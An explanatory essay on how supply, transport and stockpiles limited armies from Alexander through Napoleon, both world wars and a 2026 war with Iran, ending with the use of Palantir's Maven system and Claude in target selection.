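Armies therefore had to find most of their food on the way or bring it by water. Foraging worked best in well-farmed country soon after the harvest, and only if the army kept moving, because it stripped the land. A 1979 review in The New York Review of Books describes the Greek mercenaries stranded near Babylon in 401 BC, whose Persian ally warned them that they would starve if they went home the way they had come. Bringing food by water did not strip the land. According to *Transportation as a Constraint*, a LessWrong post, one large merchant ship of Alexander the Great's time could carry the same load as 4,000 horses.

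### How Alexander fed his army

Alexander left Macedonia in 334 BC and eventually reached India, much farther than any army could go on the supplies it carried. The historian Donald Engels tried to explain how in *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army* (1978). Ancient writers rarely mention supplies, so Engels worked from the terrain and the needs of people and animals, then checked his results against the ancient accounts. According to Bagnall's (1980) summary of the book, an army without motor vehicles could carry at most 7 to 10 days' provisions, however many pack animals it had, and could fetch food overland only from within four days' march.

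According to the LessWrong post, which takes its numbers from Engels, a horse carries 200 lb and eats 20 lb of food a day. Where there is nothing to graze, a horse loaded only with food eats all of it in ten days. This limit is much shorter than 100 days, but it comes from the same division of load by daily food.

Engels's critics mostly disputed the inputs to his calculations. A review in the New York Review of Books called his book the most important work on Alexander in a long time, but considered 200 lb too low a load for a mule. US Army tables listed loads of 400 lb for mules travelling 15 miles a day for thirty days, though those mules were probably bigger than Alexander's and had better saddles. Hammond (1983), in *Army Transport in the Fifth and Fourth Centuries*, argued that Engels had misread a Greek term for yoked animals and that Alexander's army relied heavily on wagons.

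Hammond had seen how inefficient pack animals were in occupied Greece during the Second World War. In one case, 360 mules took twelve days to carry supplies for 50 British soldiers over 150 miles of mountains, and 70 of the loads were fodder. At that rate, mules carrying only fodder would have eaten it all in about 62 days, close to ACOUP's figure of 57. If the critics are right, Alexander's army could have lasted several weeks on its own supplies instead of one or two, but it still couldn't have crossed Asia on them.

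Alexander's army made its food last longer partly by having fewer servants. His father, Philip II, had cut their number to one for every ten infantrymen, when Greek heavy infantry usually had one each. Thirty soldiers and their servants therefore came to 33 people instead of 60, so the same stores lasted nearly twice as long.

Most of the food, though, came from the people along the route. Cities often surrendered as Alexander approached, which let the army collect money and supplies without stopping to forage (Devereaux, *On the Reign of Alexander III of Macedon, the Great?*, 2024). When Tyre and Gaza resisted in 332 BC, Alexander had much of Tyre's population killed and sold Gaza's survivors into slavery. Devereaux thinks he meant to frighten other towns into surrendering, since his army would have gone hungry if it had to besiege them all. According to Isegoria's *Diplomacy and Logistics*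 (2014), messengers also went ahead to look for food and water, and local officials who surrendered usually kept their posts in return for helping the army through.

Supplying an army over long distances took good information. Engels (1980) notes in *Alexander's Intelligence System* that Alexander himself questioned the guides, scouts and prisoners in every case where the ancient accounts name the questioner, except when he had sent a subordinate on a separate mission. When the army crossed the desert between Gaza and Egypt, he had ships follow it along the coast. The crossing took seven days, for which each man would have needed 140 lb of water by modern US Army guidelines.

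### The Gedrosian desert

In 325 BC, on the way back from India, Alexander led part of his army through the Gedrosian desert, near the coast of what is now Pakistan and Iran. Livius' *Arrian on the Gedrosian desert* gives a translation of the fullest ancient account, which the Greek historian Arrian wrote more than four centuries later. The march to the Gedrosian capital took sixty days. The soldiers secretly killed the mules and horses for meat and claimed the animals had died of thirst, and Alexander pretended not to know. The men broke up wagons they could no longer drag through the sand, and left the sick behind. One night a flash flood drowned most of the women and children with the army, along with the remaining animals.

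Nobody knows how many people died. The LessWrong post says three-quarters of the soldiers died, a fraction that probably comes from Plutarch, who was describing the whole return from India. A reply in the forum thread *Gedrosian Campaign* cites the historian Peter Green's estimate that 85,000 people went in, most of them non-combatants, and no more than 25,000 came out. The editor at Livius also thinks the soldiers suffered less than the people and animals following them.

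The reason for the disaster is also uncertain. In Engels's account, Alexander planned to have a fleet supply the army, as it had on the way to Egypt, but the monsoon winds kept the ships from sailing. The people on that coast had no dealings with their neighbours, so there was hardly anyone to ask. In Arrian's account, the army instead hoped to find supplies for the fleet. Arrian adds that Alexander knew how hard the route was and wanted to outdo two earlier rulers who had lost nearly everyone there. In *Alexander the Great and the logistics of the macedonian army* (2006), another forum thread, a reader who defends Engels's book concedes that its account of the plan for this march may be speculation, but suspects that any detailed reconstruction would be.

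Knowing about the monsoon would have saved many lives if Engels is right, and so would better judgment if Arrian is right, since Alexander could have taken another route. But once the army was in the desert without ships, cleverness could do little. Six wagons for every 30 soldiers could feed them for about sixty days with good roads, grass and water, and Gedrosia had very little of any of these.

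### Napoleon in 1805 and 1812

In *Supplying War*, van Creveld (2004) examines why Napoleon succeeded in 1805 and failed in 1812. The comparison is useful because Napoleon planned both campaigns and prepared far more thoroughly for the one that failed.

In late August 1805 Napoleon sent about 200,000 men towards the Danube from the Channel coast, where they had been waiting to invade England. He had little time to organise supplies, and many of the wagons he wanted never arrived. But his corps marched by separate roads through rich German farmland just after the harvest, so each had its own strip of country to live on, and allied German states also provided food. The men often went hungry, but the army held together. On 20 October, less than four weeks after the main crossing of the Rhine, an Austrian army surrendered at Ulm. In November Napoleon took Vienna and the large stores there.

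Napoleon spent more than a year preparing to invade Russia. He filled depots in Prussia and Poland, and the one at Danzig alone was meant to feed 400,000 men for 50 days. He assembled thousands of supply wagons and waited until late June to invade so that the horses would find grass. The troops were supposed to set out with about 24 days' food, most of it in wagons. At 12 miles a day, that would last them less than 300 of the nearly 600 miles from the frontier to Moscow. He was counting on beating the Russian army early in the campaign.

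The Russians retreated when Napoleon invaded in 1812. His heavy wagons sank into the unpaved roads of Lithuania and fell behind the infantry, and thousands of horses died in the first days. The country had far fewer farms than southern Germany, and the Russians destroyed much of the food they couldn't take with them.

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought on the Russian side, later set out the losses in *On War*. Napoleon's central force had 301,000 men when it crossed the frontier. By 15 August, just before the first great battle, at Smolensk, it had 182,000. Napoleon had sent 13,500 men elsewhere, and Clausewitz thought that small battles accounted for 10,000 at most. The other 95,000 or so, nearly a third of the force, had fallen sick or dropped out in 52 days. By the time the army reached Moscow in mid-September, before the first snow, it had lost 198,000 men.

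Historians disagree about how far supply explains these losses. Typhus and dysentery spread through the army that summer, and heat, forced marches and poor discipline added to the losses. These causes are hard to separate from hunger, because hungry soldiers leave the column to look for food and may not come back, and those who stay fall ill more easily. Clausewitz blamed Napoleon for pushing his men too hard and taking too little care to feed them. But in his view the campaign failed because the Russian government stayed firm and its people stayed loyal, so a larger army in Moscow might still not have brought peace. Supply therefore explains the army's losses better than it explains the outcome of the war.

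### The culminating point and the loss-of-strength gradient

Clausewitz concluded from campaigns like this that an attacker usually gets weaker as it advances, because it leaves garrisons behind, guards a longer supply line and loses soldiers to sickness and battle. At the *culminating point*, it has just enough strength left to defend what it has taken. If it goes further, the defender can counterattack, often with more force than the original attack. Napoleon passed this point somewhere on the way to Moscow, as the Germans did in 1941.

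The endurance calculation covers only one army, but the culminating point depends on both. An attacker with plenty of food can still pass that point if the defender is gaining strength faster. The point is also hard to recognise at the time. Clausewitz thought most generals stop too early for fear of reaching it, while the boldest often go past it. Better inference would be an advantage here because it would help a general locate the point and know when to stop.

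The economist Kenneth Boulding treated distance more formally in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). His *loss-of-strength gradient* is the amount of military strength a country loses for each mile between its home base and the place where it is fighting. Suppose an attacker has strength $A$ at home and loses $c$ per mile, while a defender $d$ miles away has strength $B$. The attacker is stronger at the defender's home only if

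$$A - cd > B$$

Suppose an attacker has a strength of 100, a defender has 60, and they are 1,000 miles apart. If the attacker loses 5 points every 100 miles, it arrives with only 50, less than the defender's 60. It can arrive stronger than the defender by starting with more than 110 or by losing less than 4 points per 100 miles. In Boulding's formula, better transport can therefore substitute for a bigger army.

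The straight line is a simplification. A hundred miles by sea weakened an army far less than a hundred miles of desert, and every city that surrendered to Alexander gave him a new base from which to measure distance. An army living on carried food can also stay near full strength until the food runs out, then collapse within days.

### What a better planner could change

A better planner could make a large difference to how far an army got. Philip made the same food last nearly twice as long by leaving servants at home. Alexander got most of his supplies by persuading or frightening the people who had them. This is a fast and very large-scale example of premise 3, acquiring the means one lacks. A planner could also choose the season, find out about the winds, send ships, or stop in time.

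But nearly all of this depended on food already being within reach. Lithuania in 1812 didn't have enough for Napoleon's army, and Gedrosia had almost none for Alexander's. In such places planners were limited by how much men and animals could carry and how much they ate, and a more intelligent planner could not make a horse eat much less. A wagon that carried 1,000 kg of food and used 10 kg a day would be empty after 100 days, even if it delivered nothing to the army. Raising that limit required a different kind of transport, such as railways, which took decades to build.

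## Roads, railways and ports as limits on modern armies

Railways nearly removed the limit that horses had set, because a locomotive burns little fuel compared with the load it pulls. But trains need track, which a retreating enemy can wreck. At the *railhead*, the forward point where supplies leave the railway, an army still had to load everything onto wagons or, in the twentieth century, lorries.

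Armies also came to need supplies that farms could not provide. In the war of 1870–71 the Prussian army used only 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 rounds per gun, less than it had carried from home, according to van Creveld's figures as reported in *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”*, a 2021 review by Book and Sword. By 1914 armies could still take much of their food from the countryside, but they needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts, and later petrol, from home.

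### How much a lorry fleet delivers

*Throughput* is the quantity of supplies that a route or transport fleet delivers per day. For lorries, it depends on how much the working vehicles can hold and how long each takes to go and come back:

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{working capacity}}{\text{round-trip time}}$$

In July 1941, the working lorries of Germany's Army Group Centre could carry about 30,000 tonnes between them, according to the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*, which takes its figures from the diary of Franz Halder, chief of the German army's General Staff. If each lorry covers 200 km a day and spends one day of every trip loading and unloading, a round trip from the railhead to a front $d$ km away takes $2d/200 + 1$ days.

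| Distance from railhead (km) | Round trip (days) | Delivered per day (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 5 | 6,000 |
| 800 | 9 | 3,300 |

These lorries use up little of what they carry, unlike the wagons of earlier armies. *Supplying War* puts the range of a five-ton lorry loaded only with fuel at 5,000 miles or more, and *Efficiency of transport on Military Roads* starts from this figure. At that range, a round trip to a front 400 km away would burn at most a tenth of the load. Deliveries fall with distance because each trip takes longer, so in principle an army could compensate by getting more lorries.

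A road can carry only so many lorries a day. The British Army's 1941 pocket book allowed for 200 an hour past any point, with gaps wide enough to limit the damage from air attack. That makes 2,400 lorries over a 12-hour day, and an army that needs to move more has to use bigger vehicles, run them for longer hours or find a second road. Lorries also break down more often the harder an army drives them.

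A good planner can reduce the time spent loading and unloading more easily than the distance driven. Halving the loading time in the example would raise deliveries by a third at 100 km, but by only 6 percent at 800 km. The German army's manual allowed two hours for loading and unloading per trip. By its formula, lorries that together held 60 tonnes could make three trips a day to a point 20 km away, delivering 180 tonnes, but could deliver only 60 tonnes a day to a point 90 km away.

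### The German right wing, 1914

In 1914 Germany planned to beat France in about six weeks, then turn against Russia before it had finished mobilising. A powerful right wing would swing through Belgium and come round behind the French. The First Army, on the outside of the turn, had to cover nearly 400 miles in 42 days. Petersen (2008), in *The Schlieffen War Plan*, describes how little transport it had for this. German railways could deliver the troops to the frontier, but beyond that the planners counted on captured Belgian lines, horse-drawn wagons, a few lorries and whatever food the soldiers could find.

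The Belgians and French wrecked railways and bridges faster than German engineers could repair them. Wagons normally made only 12 miles a day, so once the troops were 60 miles past the railhead, a round trip took ten days. The First Army's 84,000 horses ate nearly two million pounds (about 900 tonnes) of fodder a day. The French harvest could not supply all of this, and some of the horses fell ill from eating green corn. Guns fell behind, and a cavalry unit had to halt after two weeks for lack of supplies and ammunition. By the Battle of the Marne in early September, about 60 percent of the lorries had broken down.

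Petersen, a Marine Corps officer, blames the failure of the German plan in 1914 on supply. That is probably too strong, because the Germans retreated from the Marne after Allied troops had advanced into a gap between two of their armies. But distance helped create that situation. The Germans had marched away from their railways, while the French fell back on theirs and used them to bring up large reinforcements.

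The German staff had foreseen many of these supply problems. Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded in 1914, had ordered exercises that confirmed them, and the head of his railway section had studied them too. Further analysis would not have given Moltke the lorries he lacked, and he went ahead with the offensive because he had no better answer to a war on two fronts.

### The German invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941

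The German army hoped to destroy the Soviet forces in two great battles, one near the border and one around Smolensk. Davie (2017), in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, reconstructs the supply arrangements. The army tripled the capacity of its long-distance lorry fleet to 60,000 tonnes, largely by taking civilian vehicles. The lorries could deliver the 32,000 tonnes a day that the invasion force needed, but only up to about 300 km from their depots. Lorries had covered the distance in France in 1940, but Moscow was about 1,000 km from the frontier. Railway troops were therefore to open a line carrying 24 trains a day for each of the three army groups.

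Those 72 trains, at 450 tonnes each, would bring about 32,000 tonnes of fuel, ammunition and some food, but no replacement soldiers, horses or equipment. Later in the war, a single army group needed 75 trains a day for normal operations and more than 100 in heavy fighting. The plan could work only if the war was nearly over by the time the army reached Smolensk.

Lorries could not have replaced the trains. Van Creveld, in a passage quoted on the website Weapons and Warfare, estimated that supplying an advance to Moscow by road would have taken at least ten times as many vehicles as the Germans had. The throughput formula gives a similar answer. At 1,000 km a round trip takes 11 days, so delivering 32,000 tonnes a day requires working lorries with a total capacity of 352,000 tonnes. With a third of its fleet under repair, the army would have had capacity for 40,000 tonnes.

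Halder's diary records that 30 or 40 trains a day reached the three army groups together towards the end of July, about half the planned number. By 11 September the average was 59 a day. A quarter of the heavy lorries were already out of action on 10 July.

Army Group Centre, which was to take Moscow, needed at least 32 trains a day in early November and got about 16. By the end of the month it was getting 31, but six or seven of those stopped short of its forward bases at Smolensk and Gomel, which were themselves hundreds of kilometres from the fighting. By then the German army had lost 30 percent of its cars and lorries, and another 55 percent needed repair. The attack stopped just outside Moscow in early December. Cold, casualties, newly arrived Soviet divisions and too few German replacements arriving by rail all contributed.

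The historian Russel Stolfi, quoted in the forum thread *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, argued that the Germans could have taken Moscow if they had kept going in August. On 15 July the army's quartermaster general thought that 17 divisions could attack Moscow while the rest of Army Group Centre stood still. A month later the group was getting about 24 trains a day instead of 14, and Stolfi concluded that it could have advanced with its entire strength.

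The supply figures support the quartermaster general more than they support Stolfi. The German plan allowed roughly 240 tonnes a day per division, so 17 divisions needed about 4,000 tonnes a day, and rather more because seven were armoured or motorised. The working lorries, whose tonnage the thread gives correctly, could deliver 6,000 tonnes at 400 km, about the distance from Smolensk to Moscow. But the whole army group, with about 50 divisions, needed twice that. Supply would have let a third of the army group reach Moscow in August, with long open flanks. As one reply in the thread points out, the Soviets had already shown they would attack such flanks.

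Supply limits were hard to judge from a distance. In the winter of 1941–42, American analysts tried to calculate whether supply had held the Germans back, but they had so little data that they reconstructed the campaign partly from *New York Times* reports. They estimated German rail capacity at 275 supply trains a day, more than four times the actual number, and overestimated ammunition use for one period about eightfold. These two errors roughly cancelled out, so the analysts still concluded correctly that the Germans had suffered temporary and local shortages. The CIA treats the report as pioneering, which it was, but good reasoning did not make up for the missing data.

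### Two ways of running a railway

In Davie's comparison, Soviet methods of running railways were much better than German ones. Only one train at a time may enter each stretch of track between signals. German freight trains ran at about 50 km/h and shared the line with trains at other speeds, so slower trains kept pulling into sidings to let faster ones pass. That required complex signalling and strong track. Soviet railways ran almost all trains at the same speed, typically 25 km/h, so none had to overtake and they could follow one another closely with primitive signals. The track also wore out more slowly.

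Soviet trains were also longer. A standard one had 120 axles and carried 650 tonnes of cargo, while a German military train had 90 axles and carried 450. At 24 trains a day, the Soviet trains would carry 15,600 tonnes and the German trains 10,800.

Soviet railway managers had spent years getting more traffic out of their lines with little new investment. Freight had roughly quadrupled in the decade to 1938, although the network had grown only slightly. Stalin's police had arrested the director of every one of the 39 lines, but the railway's working habits suited a war. Near Stalingrad in 1942, railwaymen sent loaded trains down the good track and brought empty ones back on the bad one, and used soldiers with flags where there were no signals. When empty wagons got in the way, they pushed them off the line. They could also reinforce a region with a column of 500 or 600 locomotives that brought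 its own repair crews and water pumps.

From late July to mid-November 1942, these methods delivered about 15 trains a day, or 9,750 tonnes, to the group of Soviet armies defending Stalingrad. On 20 October the German Sixth Army, which was attacking the city, received 12 trains, or 5,400 tonnes. The gap doesn't measure skill alone, because the two forces differed in size and the Germans depended on lines with wrecked bridges. But the Soviets were also running trains under difficult conditions, on secondary lines and under air attack.

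Germany prepared poorly for using the Soviet railways. In 1940 army planners asked the state railway company for information about them, but it had none because nobody had told it that the Soviet Union was a target. When a German railway headquarters opened in Brest in 1941, it had 60 men, no telephones and no route maps or timetables, and had to send locomotives out for days at a time to explore the network. Yet a detailed Soviet account of the network had been on sale in English since the 1930s, and German railway journals had published articles on it. German factories had also built hundreds of the Soviet Union's main freight engines.

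In 1941 the German army repeated mistakes that railwaymen had understood for eighty years. Herman Haupt, who ran the Union's military railways in the American Civil War, ordered in 1862 that no officer of any rank could hold up a train. Army Group Centre's transport officer did not realise until August 1941 that the army would never get 24 trains a day unless it unloaded them on arrival.

Van Creveld blamed the German railway problems mainly on the wider Soviet track, which German engineers had to narrow before their own trains could use it. Davie (2024) rejects this explanation in *A Response to ‘Russia’s Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation’*. The engineers had converted about 16,000 km of track by early August and were already unloading supplies at Orsha, well on the way to Smolensk. But they had orders to stay close behind the advancing troops, so they left the signals and locomotive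 depots unrepaired. A steam engine needs a depot about every 80 km for coal, water and maintenance, and retreating Soviet railwaymen had deliberately wrecked them. By February 1942 at least 70 percent of the German locomotives were out of service.

Incompetence therefore explains part of the German failure. A better planner could have read the published books, asked the railway company in time and had the trains unloaded, all with little effort. Replacing the depots was harder, because it took equipment, skilled workers and months of labour. Germany also had some of the best railwaymen in Europe, but its generals insisted on running the lines themselves, and a brilliant outside adviser might have fared no better.

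Longer trains could have brought 15,600 tonnes a day to the railhead, but the lorries in the example could carry only 6,000 tonnes of that another 400 km. Moving the railhead forward would have helped far more than lengthening the trains, because the same lorries could deliver 15,000 tonnes a day over 100 km. Repairing railways quickly was therefore one of the most valuable skills an advancing army could have.

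The Soviets planned their own offensives around this limit. *The Logistics of the Combined-Arms Army* (2021) explains that they divided their supply lines into stages, each a one-day round trip. Horse-drawn wagons covered the last 15 km or so to the front, and lorries covered the 75 to 105 km behind that. In a typical offensive of about ten days, an ordinary army would advance about 150 km and a tank army about 300 km, living mostly on stocks they had built up beforehand and carried with them. Then they stopped until the railway reached them, while another group of armies attacked elsewhere.

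The Soviet Union made about 12 percent fewer shells and mortar bombs than Britain during the Second World War, for armed forces nearly three times as large, according to *Managing Shortage* (Davie, 2024). Its central supply staff made the scarce ammunition go further by sending it to the armies that were about to attack and letting quiet sectors go short, whereas the Germans tried to keep every division stocked to a standard level.

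In January 1945 a Soviet offensive in Poland advanced about 550 km instead of the planned 350. The troops captured a working railway and its trains beyond the river Vistula, and engineers rebuilt a bridge over the river in 9 days instead of the expected 20. Even so, supplies ran short once heavy fighting began on the river Oder. Good organisation had greatly extended the range of Soviet attacks, but by 1945 the army also had more cranes, power tools and foreign lorries than at the start of the war.

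### Rommel in North Africa, 1941–42

General Erwin Rommel arrived in Libya in February 1941 to help the Italians hold it, and soon began trying to conquer Egypt. Almost everything his army used had to cross the Mediterranean, pass through a Libyan port and go on by road. The only all-weather road, Vannoy notes in a history of the campaign, followed the coast from Tripoli to the Egyptian frontier.

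At El Alamein, where his advance ended in July 1942, Rommel was nearly 1,400 miles (2,200 km) from Tripoli. At 200 km a day, with a day for loading, a round trip would have taken 23 days. A lorry carrying fuel might have burned more than half its load on the way there and back. Working lorries with a total capacity of 1,000 tonnes would then have delivered about 20 tonnes of fuel a day. At this distance, lorries begin to resemble wagons whose animals ate from the load. Benghazi and Tobruk were much closer to the front, but both were smaller ports within easier reach of British bombers.

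Rommel blamed his shortages on the Italians. Many later accounts blame the British ships and aircraft at Malta, an island on the direct route between Italy and Libya. In *Supplying War*, van Creveld argued that the main causes were on land. According to Book and Sword's summary, he held that Rommel had a generous allotment of lorries and fuel, but that the ports could not have supported a larger force and there were never enough lorries or tyres for such a long road. Van Creveld may have shifted his emphasis over time, since *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* lists a 1974 article in which he gave Malta a key role and called the shortage of fuel the most serious problem.

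*Supplying War* also treats the sinking of several oil tankers at critical moments in 1942 as luck. Book and Sword points out that *Supplying War* came out in 1977, only a couple of years after the wartime codebreaking became widely known. The British had been reading Axis messages about shipping and could choose which ships to attack. This information had a large effect because the whole army depended on a few vessels.

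The explanations are easier to reconcile than they seem, because supplies had to travel by ship, through a port and then by road. The stage with the least capacity set the limit, and that stage changed from month to month. A safer sea crossing would have brought more supplies to Tripoli without shortening the road to Egypt. But when Rommel was short of petrol for his next battle, losing one tanker could matter a great deal.

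The British had the same trouble when they were winning. After their victory at El Alamein in November 1942, the 1st Armoured Division tried to cut off Rommel's retreat across the desert but ran out of petrol because three days of heavy rain had bogged down its supply vehicles. Rommel's survivors got away along the paved road, according to another excerpt on Weapons and Warfare. The British still advanced 778 miles in about 20 days, which shows how far an army could go for a short time if its opponent was in no state to fight.

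### The Allied halt in autumn 1944

The Western Allies in 1944 had far more lorries and fuel than the Germans, but they also ran short. Their plan assumed that the Germans would defend one river after another across France. Ruppenthal's *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* compares this plan with what happened. The Allies expected to reach the Seine 90 days after the Normandy landings, then pause for at least a month to build up supplies. After seven slow weeks near the coast, they broke through, reached the Seine on day 79 and kept going. Between 25 August and 12 September they advanced over ground that the plan had allowed 260 days to cover.

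Railways and pipelines could not keep up with the armies, so lorries had to carry supplies 300 to 400 miles from Normandy. In early September the American First Army received 3,300 tons a day and the Third Army 2,500, about half of what they needed. The Americans immobilised three newly arrived divisions to use their lorries to supply the others.

The best-known lorry service, the Red Ball Express, provides a check on the throughput formula. *Transportation Developments*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, gives figures for the service's best week at long range, at the end of September. About 5,400 lorries carried 5.3 tons each, and an average round trip of 714 miles took 71.2 hours. With every lorry running all the time, the formula gives about 9,600 tons a day. The service actually carried 8,209, or 85 percent of that. The pace also ruined vehicles. By then the army was repairing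 1,500 a day, and tired or reckless drivers caused many of the losses.

Van Creveld examined whether the war in Europe could have ended in 1944. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery wanted to give all the supplies to a single thrust into northern Germany, and others thought General George Patton's Third Army could have made the thrust further south. Ruppenthal thinks supporters of both proposals underestimated the difficulty of supply. In late September, the American supply service could guarantee enough for one army to attack, provided all other American forces went on the defensive. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, decided that a drive deep into Germany would have to wait for the port of Antwerp.

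Supply was only part of the reason for the halt. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, from the same official history, also attributes it to the Germans having reorganised behind their border fortifications. The supply shortage mattered partly because it gave them time to do so.

Some of the supply problems were avoidable. Williams blames unclear lines of command, poor supply planning and the decision not to seize key ports in Brittany in *A Marine Corps Logistician Examines Logistics Planning and Execution During Operation OVERLORD*. Forgoing the ports was a reasonable gamble, since the troops who turned east instead helped destroy most of a German army. The delay at Antwerp is harder to defend. The British captured the city in early September with its docks largely intact, but the Germans still held the river between the docks and the sea, and no supplies came through until late November.

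The Americans got better at running lorries. In October they opened the White Ball Route from Le Havre and Rouen, where coordination was poor and lorries waited a long time at the depots. An average of 29 lorry companies delivered about 1,380 tons a day over 113 miles. The ABC Haul, which opened at Antwerp at the end of November, used 16 companies to deliver about 2,090 tons a day over 90 miles. Measured in ton-miles, each company on the ABC Haul did more than twice as much work. Some of this came from bigger vehicles, but the ABC Haul also had about two trailers for every engine unit, so drivers could drop one trailer and leave with another already loaded.

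That is a substantial gain for a few months' learning, and it supports premise 2, that a better planner can get much more out of the same resources. The gain was largest on short routes, where loading took up much of the trip. The shorter route became available through the opening of Antwerp, which had taken weeks of fighting.

### Van Creveld and his critics

John Lynn, another military historian, challenged van Creveld's view that armies before 1914 mostly lived off the country. Lynn argued that early modern armies depended on storehouses and fixed routes much more than van Creveld allowed, and complained that van Creveld had left out naval warfare and American experience. Davie says historians still don't agree on how military supply worked. Soviet practice in the 1940s doesn't fit either view neatly, since Soviet armies collected around half their food locally, stocked up by rail before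 an attack and then lived on what they carried.

The dispute matters less for the twentieth-century campaigns than for the earlier ones, because everyone agrees that armies could not forage for shells. Van Creveld's doubts about detailed planning matter more here. He emphasised how quickly the elaborate Allied plans of 1944 failed once the fighting started. Book and Sword objects that he never says what the planners should have done instead. The Allied schedule failed because the planners wrongly forecast where the Germans would stand and fight. With a better forecast, they might have put more effort into ports and lorries. Soviet planners relied less on such forecasts. They expected every offensive to run out of supplies, decided roughly where that would happen and had railway troops ready to follow.

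The same review includes another reader's complaint that *Supplying War* concentrates on moving supplies and covers too little about making them. In many wars since the book was published, armies have had to fight with the weapons they owned on the first day.

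## Stockpiles and production: from the V-2 to AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

A stockpile is the weapons or goods already made and available, and a production rate is how many new ones arrive each month or year. An army can empty a stockpile in days, but its suppliers usually need years to raise production by much. Even after developing the atomic bomb, the United States had only a handful of them at first.

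If a force starts with $S$ missiles, fires $u$ a day and receives $p$ new ones a day, and it fires faster than it receives, the number of days its stock lasts is

$$T = \frac{S}{u - p}$$

The United States had about 3,100 Tomahawks, cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, before it went to war with Iran in February 2026, according to an estimate by CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in Altman (2026), *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report*. *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours*, from FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, counts 375 fired in the first four days, or about 94 a day, while factories were making 85 a year. At that pace the stock would have lasted 33 days. Raising production to 1,000 a year, as the manufacturer plans, would have added only one day, while firing twice as fast would have cut the total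 to less than 17 days.

Faster decisions empty a stockpile sooner if forces also fire more missiles each day, but the total fired need not rise. Striking a fixed list of targets in half the time takes the same number of missiles, and destroying enemy launchers early saves the interceptors needed to shoot down what those launchers would have fired.

### German rockets and jets

Germany began firing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at Paris and London in September 1944. It carried a warhead of about a tonne for some 320 km and fell faster than sound, so nobody could intercept it or hear it coming. No other country had a comparable weapon. Germany launched roughly 3,000 in about seven months, mostly at London and Antwerp, and many missed their aiming point by miles. Their warheads weighed about 3,000 tonnes in total, less than British aircraft dropped on Dortmund in a single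 raid in March 1945.

The V-2 programme cost about $500 million at wartime prices, around a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. The rocket burned alcohol, and distilling enough for one launch took about 30 tonnes of potatoes. Concentration-camp prisoners assembled it in tunnels under the Harz mountains, and more people probably died making it than were killed by its strikes. In The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war*, two US Air Force officers cite some historians' view that Germany's missiles were a strategic mistake because they took industrial capacity away from more ordinary weapons. If so, Germany's large lead in engineering did not extend to its leaders' decisions about what to build. But more fighter aircraft would not have helped much either, because by late 1944 Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots.

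Those shortages also limited the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter in regular service. It flew at about 540 mph, about 100 mph faster than the best American escort fighter. It was not especially expensive, and each of its engines took about 375 hours of labour to build, against 1,400 for a common German piston engine. But Germany had little nickel or chromium for heat-resistant alloys, so the designers used coated steel, and an engine often wore out after 10 to 25 hours of flying. Mass production of the engine began only in mid-1944. Hitler's insistence on using the plane as a bomber also delayed it, though most historians think the engines caused more of the delay.

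The Me 262 jet could burn a cruder fuel than petrol, but its pilots had to train on planes that needed petrol. American bombers began attacking Germany's synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, and German output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to about 5,000 in September. New pilots went into combat with far less flying time than their opponents. Germany built about 1,400 of the jets, and perhaps 300 of them fought.

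On 18 March 1945, 37 Me 262 jet fighters attacked more than 1,200 American bombers with some 600 escorts. They shot down 12 bombers and a fighter and lost three of their own, a ratio of more than four to one, but about 99 percent of the bombers survived. The delay in fielding the jets mattered so much because far more of them a year earlier might have shot down too many bombers for daylight raids to continue.

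### Maven and Claude

Germany had advanced weapons but couldn't produce or support enough of them. The United States in 2026 already had excellent weapons in large numbers and had added AI to choose targets faster.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, American planners were using the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified possible targets, found the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggested a weapon and a line of attack. Anthropic's Claude model had been part of the system since late 2024. Using both, a commander could ask for a list of missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports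 and produce a new list within minutes. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and has turned to other AI companies.

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says that humans alone could not have kept up that pace. By 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Boot's *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons* gives a similar total for American and Israeli forces combined. The White House figures imply an average of just over 300 targets a day after the first day, about a third of the opening pace. Planners had presumably prepared much of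 the opening list before the war, so neither rate shows how fast Maven could find new targets.

Nobody outside the US military can say how much the AI contributed. There was no similar campaign without AI for comparison, and the published accounts don't give the number of targets Claude proposed, the number officers rejected, or the number worth a missile. The same forces also had experienced crews, control of the air and precise intelligence about where Iran's leaders were. The claims about speed come largely from the Pentagon, and the official who called the system revolutionary was speaking at a Palantir conference. RUSI adds that it is unclear how closely people supervised the automated steps.

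Faster targeting also did nothing to correct bad data, and at 1,000 targets a day people have less time to notice errors. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary American assessment found that the intelligence maps had never been updated. Klare considers it unclear whether AI played a part. RUSI thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved at some stage, but blames the commanders and analysts who failed to check.

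### What the coalition fired

Researchers at the Payne Institute in Colorado used public reports to count the munitions used by the United States, Israel and the Gulf states, including *interceptors*, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. FPRI's article gives their count for the first 96 hours as 5,197. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* gives a total of 11,294 by day 16. The average rate therefore fell from about 1,300 a day in the first four days to about 510 a day over the next twelve.

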